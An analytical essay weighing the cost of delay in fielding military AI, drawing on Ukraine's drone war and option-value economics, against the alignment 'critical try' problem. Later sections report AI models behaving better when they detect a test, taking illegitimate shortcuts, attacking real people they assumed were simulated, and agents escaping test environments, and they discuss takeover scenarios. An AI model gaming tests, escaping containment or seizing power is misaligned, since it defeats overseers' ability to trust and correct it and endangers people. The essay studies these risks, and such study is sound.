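Anyone who argues for caution has to count the losses that delay can cause. While an army spends a month testing a new classifier without acting on its output, it still defends people with the old one. If the old one misses more enemy drones, some of those people die, and no later fix can undo their deaths. Delay can also lose ground and, in the worst case, a war.

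Ukraine provides the best evidence of the harm caused by delay. Its soldiers are outnumbered, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Even a robot that often breaks down can carry some ammunition forward in a soldier's place, so each month without it puts more soldiers at risk.

The clearest figures come from air defence. By spring 2026 Ukraine was destroying most of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones, many with cheap interceptor drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). The faster drones could cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). Maksym Zhorin,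 deputy commander of an army corps, wrote that Ukraine had lost the initiative and did not know what to do about the jets (Digi.no, *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*).

That summer Ukraine stopped only 50–60% of the jet drones. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* puts the figure for October at 66%. In the last full week of November it reached 77%. Russia launched 1,126 jet drones that week and 255 escaped interception, whereas 450 to 563 would have escaped at the summer rates, as Muchitsch (2026) calculates in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. Each week's delay in reaching the November rate would have let through roughly 200 to 300 more drones. Nobody can reliably convert those drones into a number of deaths, because Russia also uses missiles and bombs, but its strikes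 of all kinds killed 534 civilians in October, including 16 children, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

In the harm model's terms, Ukraine cut the failure rate by about half in some four months, a fix effectiveness of 0.43 to 0.55. These figures come from Ukraine's own military, and a single week's figure can be misleading. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports the record rate that the air force announced on 30 September, but the rate for all of October was much lower.

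### How fast are the updates?

A manager at one Ukrainian company told Adamowski (2026), for *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*, that its development cycles usually take weeks. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes of weeks or even days. These figures are for development, whereas the correction loop ends only when units have the fix. Measured to that point, the documented cases took months:

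| Change | Start | In use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's response to jet drones | Mass attacks, July 2026 | 77% interception, late November 2026 | About 4 months |
| Russian drone antenna that resists jamming | Ukraine's interception rate peaks, May 2024 | New layout, January 2025 | About 8 months |
| Next two antenna designs | January 2025 | March and June 2025 | 2 to 3 months each |
| Modem that reports a Russian drone's position | First one found, November 2023 | On almost all drones, June 2025 | About 19 months |

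The Russian dates come from CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a history of Russia's version of the Shahed. The first modem was in a 3D-printed box taped to a drone's tail fin. Russia could try an idea quickly this way, but equipping the whole fleet was slow.

Testing does not seem to have been the main cause of Ukraine's delays. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame military and political leaders who failed to anticipate the jet drones, although CSIS dates the first jet-powered Shahed over Ukraine to January 2024. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect, have a similar history. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukraine began experimenting with them in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. By September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

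Ukrainian companies also test their weapons. The maker of one faster interceptor drone told Adamowski in September that it would release the drone only after finishing its tests. Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that delay kills, but much weaker evidence that testing causes the delay. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* quotes Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, as saying that "whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive". She proposed that engineers forecast Russian technology six months to a year ahead.

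### Which of these failures were recoverable?

Most of the faults that Ukraine and Russia fixed this way were recoverable. With jamming, for example, a force usually loses one cheap drone at a time. Even when air defenses miss a Shahed and people may die, Ukraine as a country survives, and the failure is repeatable and observable.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that using software to steer drones without a radio link raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80%, so the improvement might be fourfold or less than twofold. Neither figure shows what the unsuccessful drones struck. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces may expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". That may be good enough against a trench, but in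 a village the same radius can include several houses.

Misidentification is much harder to recover from. A gun crew with six seconds has little time to tell a friendly aircraft from a Shahed, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine list fighter jets and army aviation among the forces that hunt the drones. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that jammers can also cause fratricide by cutting off friendly units' communications. They also found that people kept control of lethal decisions in Ukraine. The country's fast updates to engines, links and navigation are therefore a poor guide to the effects of equally fast updates to software that chooses its own targets.

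The enemy also limits how long each fix stays useful. Russia has begun to give its drones stored map images to steer by, so Ukraine's jamming of satellite signals is less useful than it was (Murdoch 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). If an improvement stays useful for 90 days, a 30-day safety review takes away a third of its value. If it stays useful for ten years, the same review takes away less than 1%. Delay therefore takes away much more of the value of a drone's navigation software than of a missile-warning system that a country expects to keep for decades.

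### What is waiting worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how to value waiting when a choice cannot be undone. Their example was wild land that nobody can restore once it is developed, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If people will know more later, leaving the land alone has an extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and waiting brings new information.

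Suppose an army can install new air-defence software now or test it for six months first. Either way, it will stop using the software at the end of the year. Installing it means scrapping the old system, so the army cannot go back. In each half-year the software saves 40 people whom the old system would have failed to protect. But there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it also kills 140 people by mistake in each half-year, a net loss of 100. Six months of testing would reveal the flaw. The expected number of lives saved is:

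Field now: 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 24

Test first: 0.8 × 40 = 32

Testing first saves eight more lives than fielding the weapon now, even though it gives up half a year of protection. A planner who compared fielding now only with never fielding would choose to field now, because that saves 24 lives.

If the army waited six months without learning anything and then installed the software, it would expect to save only 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 lives. The information is therefore worth 20 lives, which economists call the quasi-option value. They call the net gain from waiting, eight lives, the Dixit–Pindyck option value. Traeger (2014) explains how the two are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

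The example allows only an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can choose a level in between, as an army does when it equips one battery first.

### When does early fielding win?

Wild land is still there after a year of waiting, but waiting during a war can do irreversible harm. Suppose that in the first half-year the enemy introduces a jet drone that only the new software, flawed or not, can stop, and that c more people die because the army waits. Testing first then saves 32 − c lives, so the army should field the software now if c is more than eight.

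The answer also depends on whether the army can withdraw the software, whether it would notice the flaw in use, and whether testing would find it:

| Situation | Field now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The army cannot go back, and tests reveal the flaw | 24 | 32 |
| The same, but waiting costs 20 further lives | 24 | 12 |
| The army keeps the old system and is sure to notice a flaw within six months | 44 | 32 |
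| The army keeps the old system but has only a 1 in 10 chance of noticing | 26 | 32 |
| The army cannot go back, and tests have an even chance of revealing the flaw | 24 | 22 |
| The army keeps the old system and is sure to notice, but a flaw costs 10,000 lives in the first six months | −1,936 | 32 |

Early fielding can therefore be the safer choice even without an enemy offensive, as long as the army can withdraw the software and has at least a 40% chance of noticing a flaw in the first six months. The chance is probably that high for a flaw that brings down friendly jets, but it may well be lower for one that kills civilians in places investigators cannot reach.

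Early fielding is also slightly safer if tests have only a 50% chance of revealing the flaw. But if the flaw could kill 10,000 people, as in the last row, early fielding makes sense only if waiting would lead to nearly 2,000 additional deaths. A country might face such a choice when fighting for survival, but rarely in peacetime.

### Do the risks of slowness outweigh those of imperfect alignment?

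Hegseth's memorandum answers yes for his whole department. On these numbers the claim is true of some systems and false of others.

He also tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". That means treating every delay as if it were as harmful as in wartime, even a delay to an office chatbot whose users could easily wait another month. His supporters can reply that a weapon has to be ready before the war starts, and that Ukraine suffered because its leaders prepared too late for the jet drones. That is a good reason to start early, but a six-month delay for testing leads to the fewest deaths in peacetime, so a force that starts early has time to test.

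Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memorandum measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact". The administration's position has shifted somewhat since January. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in two presidential directives from June, though both directives also state faster adoption as a goal.

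Even a single weapon can need more than one answer. Take an interceptor drone that recognises its targets with a camera, in a city under attack from jet drones:

| What the update changes | Likely harm if it is wrong | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|
| Motor and frame | The interceptor misses or breaks up | Field it after short flight tests |
| Navigation under jamming | The interceptor gets lost and may fall on someone | Field it quickly, away from crowded districts at first |
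| Target recognition | The interceptor chases a friendly helicopter | Run it silently before letting it steer |
| Launching without a person's approval | Several wrong launches before anyone steps in | Add it last, with a limit on launches |

A single rule for the whole force on how quickly to field weapons would either delay the motor needlessly or rush the recognition software into use. The parts also affect each other. A faster motor gives the camera less time to recognise a target, so changing the motor means testing the recognition software again. This retesting is a lot of work in Ukraine, which approves two to three new drone models a day (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

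### Who takes the risk?

The calculations so far count every life equally. Suppose the 40 people saved in each half-year are the army's own soldiers, and the 140 whom a flaw would kill are civilians in another country. A commander who counts only soldiers expects to save 80 by fielding now and 40 by waiting. That commander would use the software even if it were flawed, so the test results would not change the decision.

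Economists have found the same tendency in land development. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* concludes that private decision-makers invest more than is best for society when development damages the environment.

Few commanders are that indifferent, and concern for their careers can also make them too cautious. The Navy relieved the captain of the Gettysburg after the ship shot down a friendly jet, but inquiries seldom examine who died because a weapon arrived six months late. Hegseth may therefore be right that officials give too little weight to the harm delay causes. But commanders fear blame less, and so are under the most pressure to hurry, when a weapon's mistakes would kill foreign civilians whose deaths the force may never record.

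Allies can also bear the risk without having much say. The British airmen killed in the Tornado had no control over the software or training of the American battery that shot them down. Ukraine's position is easier to defend because a stray interceptor would mostly endanger the people it is meant to protect, whereas an American targeting system used over Iran protects one population and endangers another.

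### What if the opponent fields first?

Supporters of early fielding can argue that the opponent won't wait. According to CSIS, Russia tries out changes to its drones in combat and quickly drops those that fail. Each success makes delay more harmful for Ukraine. In the example, fielding early became the better choice once the enemy had its jet drone.

An opponent's haste can also backfire, and a force gains nothing by rushing to match a feature that doesn't work. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Shahed-type drones rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. What appears to be a Russian technical report attributes the rise to a badly designed antenna, though it is unclear whether those drones carried that model.

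When two rivals are at peace, each state's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each has the choice in the first row of the table, and a state that waits while its rival fields early saves 20 fewer lives on average. If both wait, each saves 32. If one expects the other to field early, waiting would save only 12, so it fields early too, and each saves 24. Both would prefer to wait if they could be sure the other would, which makes inspections and agreements valuable. If being first also brings an advantage worth more than eight lives, each state will field early whatever it expects the other to do, unless an agreement can penalise it for doing so.

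This reply is weakest for systems that could start a war by mistake. Suppose one state lets software answer an apparent attack, and the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war over a false alarm. If a rival installs a similar system in response, the chance of an accidental war roughly doubles for both.

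## Is AI alignment the same problem?

If software started a nuclear war by mistake, there might be nobody left who could fix it. Some AI researchers expect the same difficulty on a larger scale. They think a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower everyone, so people would discover the fault only when it was too late to fix.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that failure would leave humanity unable to try again.

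Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that developers cannot train a system able to kill everyone by letting it do so and then correcting it. They have to train and test where a failure does little harm, usually with weaker systems, and rely on the results still holding when a system becomes dangerous. He expects many of them not to hold, because some faults appear only in more capable systems. Deception is his main example. A weak model gains little by pretending to share its developers' goals, but a stronger one may work out that pretending will get it through their tests.

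He also thinks a careful developer cannot solve the problem by stopping at a safe level. He estimates that five other developers could build a dangerous system within two years of the first. He still expects that people with unlimited retries would solve alignment within a century.

### Viking 1 and the Maginot Line

In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky suggested calling this the problem of irretrievability, because people kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot". One of his examples involves a software update to a machine already in use.

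NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they built the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and the engineers never regained contact.

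Here the last step of the correction loop, distributing the fix, made further fixes impossible. A force can reverse a bad update only while it can still reach the machine. If an update disables a drone's radio, a technician can plug in a cable after the drone lands, but nobody can do that for a lander on Mars or for most missile-warning satellites.

One reader objected that the Viking mistake was made on Earth, where more careful testing could have caught it. That is fair, and it is also a reason to test updates before sending them, because the engineers could not do the missing tests afterwards.

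Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to win. France had learned from the First World War and from many smaller battles, but it could not rebuild its defences after the defeat.

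Several readers corrected the history of the Maginot Line. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux, who says the French built it to push any German attack north into the Low Countries, where their army could meet it. The fortifications largely did this. The disaster happened because the Germans also attacked through the Ardennes, south of the main Allied force, and encircled it. Yudkowsky replied that French war games had revealed this weakness and the high command had dismissed it. Another reader gave more of the credit to the glider troops who captured Eben-Emael, though that fort was Belgian and not part of the line.

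These corrections place the mistake in the plan around the fortifications rather than in the fortifications themselves, which weakens the argument only slightly. A more important objection for AI is that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. Having a single try makes failure much worse, but it does not mean that failure is likely.

France also had allies. Britain and the United States learned from the defeat, kept fighting and helped to liberate France in 1944. The alliance survived a failure that the French army could not correct. If an AI system disempowered all of humanity, nobody would be left to do what the allies did.

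### How much can weaker systems teach?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts that there will be a critical try. But in 2022 he complained that Yudkowsky often moved from this claim to the much stronger one that people can learn nothing useful about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot, through much the same trial and error as in other engineering. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the deception and find a remedy.

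Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied the value of experiments but doubts that people will learn enough from them in time. Experiments could be extremely valuable and still fall short, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much of what people learn from survivable failures will still be true in the dangerous case.

Some invented numbers show why this quantity matters so much. Suppose a dangerous system would have n separate faults, any of which would be fatal. Developers remove a fault if it appears in weaker systems and if their fix still works in the stronger one. If the chance of removing each fault is r, the chance of removing them all is rⁿ:

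| Chance of removing each fault | 1 fault | 3 faults | 10 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 94% | 82% |

The middle row describes developers who see 90% of the faults early and whose fixes carry over 90% of the time. They would learn a lot from weaker systems but, with ten faults, would probably still fail. But the table assumes that each fault needs its own fix. A method that made models reliably honest might remove most of the ten at once, which would bring the outlook closer to the first column. Nobody has measured r or n, so neither side can settle the question with a calculation like this one.

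Spaceflight offers examples for both sides. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapour most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the probe and understood the relevant physics, but they had not reproduced 11 months of weightlessness. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to the Moon landing, which people got right the first time after practising under safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

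AI developers understand the inside of their models much less well than NASA's engineers understood valves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any of their most advanced training runs of a certain type. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument like those used in other dangerous industries. But the company admits that it is hard to make such an argument as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons will carry over for a similar reason, but OpenAI concludes that it should keep improving the evidence.

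Researchers can also try to produce faults before they would arise on their own, for example by training a weak model to deceive them and then looking for a cure. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they predicted the right faults, managed to create them and found cures that still worked in a stronger system, but he thinks that is a lot to ask.

### Does there have to be a critical try?

Carlsmith examined the idea of a critical try in 2024 and found it imprecise. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because the water might be poisoned and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. People drink it anyway because poison is very unlikely. So a critical try is worrying only if there is a real chance of failure.

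He then asked when the first one would come. His answer depends on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Until AI systems have it, people can survive their bad choices. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which systems could gain such power:

| How AI systems could hold decisive power | What would lead to disaster | Can people avoid giving them this power? |
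|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems could take over together | They all try, and coordinate | This is harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems could do it separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | This is harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
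| Several systems could do it separately over a long time | Many seek power, one after another | This is easier than the short-term case, because people have time to correct each failure |

The first two rows conflict. To stop a superhuman AI hacker, people may need an equally capable AI defending their networks. No single system could then take over, but the attacking and defending AIs might be able to do so together. Carlsmith suggests limiting their opportunities to coordinate, which he thinks could work for systems only somewhat more capable than people.

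In the last two rows, the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct failures. Suppose they need 30 days to regain control of a system. If one slips out of control every six months, there will usually be none out of control, but if one does so every three days, there will be about ten at any time. Copies of the same model are especially likely to fail around the same time, like the 300 weapons with a shared flaw. Carlsmith adds that a war could trigger such failures, because disorder might make an attempt to gain power more promising for many systems at once.

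Yudkowsky objects that a plan to spread power among many AI systems also has to work the first time. The plan might still make a fatal failure less likely, though he is right that it does not remove the danger. Similarly, limiting how many shots an air-defence battery can fire saves lives without correcting its software.

Passing the first critical try would not end the risk, because developers would go on to build more powerful systems. Suppose the first generation has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the nth generation has a chance of 10%/n. Each generation is safer than the last, but the chance of surviving ten generations is 74%, the chance of surviving a thousand is 47%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero as more are built. If the risk falls faster, as 10%/n², the chance of surviving every generation levels off at about 84%. People would therefore have to get better at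 alignment quickly as well as steadily.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists study a mathematical version of this problem. In a standard example, a learner faces a row of slot machines and does not know which pays best. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would have by always playing the best machine. Good algorithms guarantee that average regret per round falls towards zero. They can do so because they try every machine often enough to learn what it pays, and trying a bad machine loses only a few coins.

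Suppose the learner faces ten buttons instead of the machines, and one button destroys it. An algorithm that tries every button is certain to press that one. Making fewer mistakes over time does not help, because the algorithm does not survive the first. A learner that never presses an untried button stays safe but learns nothing.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what changes if the learner can ask for help. In each round of their model, the learner meets a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner aims to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of getting through every round. Even if it has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only about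 37%.

They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any algorithm must either keep querying the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

They then prove a positive result under two main assumptions. One is that lessons transfer between similar situations: if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between the two. The other is that the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough for ordinary algorithms to learn when nothing is at stake. (The class must be simple in a stricter sense if an opponent is free to choose every situation.)

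The algorithm learns a rule from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. It queries the mentor when the rule proposes an action that the mentor's earlier answers do not include for any sufficiently similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with a query falls towards zero, and the algorithm's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round approaches the mentor's.

So a learner can become nearly independent without first making the fatal mistakes, if someone else already knows how to avoid them. High-reliability organisations rely on something similar when they train newcomers beside experienced staff. The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will be safer than its mentor.

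The assumptions would be hard to meet in air defence. A descending Tornado closely resembled an anti-radiation missile to the Patriot computer in 2003, but the two required opposite responses. A mentor would also have needed to answer within seconds and with a correct picture of the sky, which the captain of the Gettysburg lacked.

The mentor of a highly capable AI system might also have to recognise the safe action in work that no person can do or fully check. The proof assumes that the learner asks whenever its algorithm tells it to, so it does not cover a model that has learned to hide its doubts because asking gets in the way of its goal.

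### Can a model tell when people are testing it?

An ordinary software flaw has the same effect whether or not the system is being tested. Patriot's computer mislabelled aircraft in tests as well as in Iraq, so the Army could have learned about the fault before the war. But a capable AI model can detect signs that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in real use.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports figures Anthropic published for its recent models. An automated investigator examined each model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 32% with Opus 5, this evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave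 little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by taking an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the results very tentative. The work took a couple of days, covered a single task, and used only the change to the instructions that had been most revealing in earlier tests.

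Still, the experiment shows how a tester could overestimate the effect of a repair. Someone who measured 34% before a repair and 7% after it would put the fix effectiveness at about 0.8, but the experiment produced both figures without any repair.

Test awareness also weakens the statistics of a clean record. Suppose a model fails with probability p in real use but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does in a share a of trials. Testers will then see failures at the lower rate of:

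(1 − a) × p

By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would normally put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises nine in ten of the trials as tests, the same record only puts the failure rate in real use below about 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the record sets no upper limit on that rate.

Developers therefore also rely on monitors, often other AI models, that watch what a system does while it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that allow this monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

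The opposite error is possible too. During one of the institute's own tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results with other companies' models, and advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model appears to think nothing is real.

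Alignment researchers have some advantages over weapons investigators. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one sentence and compare the results, as peralice did. Weapons investigators cannot rerun the Tornado shootdown with the same crew. Alignment researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, even when its answers do not mention it. If these methods become reliable, they could reveal hidden faults while the consequences are still survivable.

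### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had to correct a failure of this general kind in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped their closed test environment and took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them, paused training for two weeks and announced better controls in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that another model under test gained unauthorized internet access on 20 September. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its controls, and it again paused training of its most advanced models.

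This failure was repeatable, since something similar had happened two months earlier, and observable, since a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. It was also survivable, because the company still had its engineers, its records and the ability to turn the model off. That supports Christiano's expectation that people will get useful warnings before the critical try.

The correction worked less well than the detection. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. The August changes evidently addressed too narrow a cause, much as the Army's standby rule for Patriot launchers did in 2003.

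The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains these models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system gives the order, so a failure that nobody notices can go on for much longer.

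OpenAI may also have missed something in September. Kahn reports that an outside research firm, Transluce, found evidence of another possible incident on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops. Each pause gives OpenAI another chance to learn, as long as it can also stop the next failure.

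### When a general model helps to choose targets

Set side by side, a weapon flaw and a fault in a capable AI model differ most in how easily people can observe them:

| Condition | Ordinary flaw in a weapon | Fault in a highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Testers can often recreate it, but the next war may be different | Researchers can rerun the same model at will, but the next model may have new faults |
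| Observable | The flaw is the same whether or not anyone is testing | The model may behave better when it suspects a test |
| Survivable | Usually, for the force; perhaps not, if it starts a nuclear war | So far, yes; perhaps not, once a system could stop people from correcting it |

Most weapon software belongs entirely in the middle column. A program that steers a drone by comparing camera pictures with a map cannot recognize when it is being tested. The two problems overlap when a force gives a general AI model a role in targeting or command, as the United States did when it used Claude to rank targets in Iran. Hegseth's Agent Network project, meant to develop agents for battle management, would extend that role.

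Such a model could undermine silent operation, one of the best safeguards for weapons. A general model that can read its own past recommendations might infer that no strike ever follows them, and a clean record would then be much weaker evidence. Testers can make that inference harder by mixing recorded and live data and by hiding what happens after a recommendation. They can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test.

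A model that mistakes a war for an exercise would be at least as dangerous. Armies rehearse with simulated enemies and invented casualties, so a real target list may look much like a training one. Telling the model the list is real might not be enough, given how Mythos 5 behaved.

Frequent updates make these checks harder to rely on. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded very differently to the same sentence about a benchmark, although one directly replaced the other. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a force could install a new version that scores better mainly because it more often detects that it is being tested. Officers would read the higher score as an improvement in safety and might therefore remove a human check.

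In command, a model's advice can be dangerous, as well as its errors about objects. Language models have escalated readily in simulated nuclear crises, and two rival governments might consult copies of the same model, or models with similar training. The models' mistakes could then coincide, as in Carlsmith's short-term case. As armies give AI systems more authority, people keep less strength in reserve to stop them. That would bring the critical try closer even if no single system became much more capable.

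The comparison is imperfect, however. A flaw in a missile has no goals, so it does not resist repair, although an enemy may interfere. Viking 1 lost its update link by accident, whereas a misaligned model might cut such a link deliberately if correction would hinder its goals. Physical constraints such as range and ammunition supply also limit the harm a weapon can do, but a model can run copies of itself on as many computers as it can access.

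In other respects, the weapons problem is harder. OpenAI could stop training for 11 days and lose little except time, but an army under attack cannot switch off its air defences for that long. Developers can also make many of their mistakes in a laboratory, whereas an army's mistakes in battle kill people immediately, and an opponent is trying to cause more of them.

Investigators of friendly-fire shootdowns have wreckage, recordings and survivors' accounts, but nobody has observed a fatal alignment failure on the scale that Yudkowsky fears. Patriot's record therefore cannot show how likely such a failure is, though it is evidence that an organisation can know about a fault for years, as the Army did with its IFF equipment, and still not fix it. An AI company under pressure to release its next model could likewise fail to act on a warning from its own tests.
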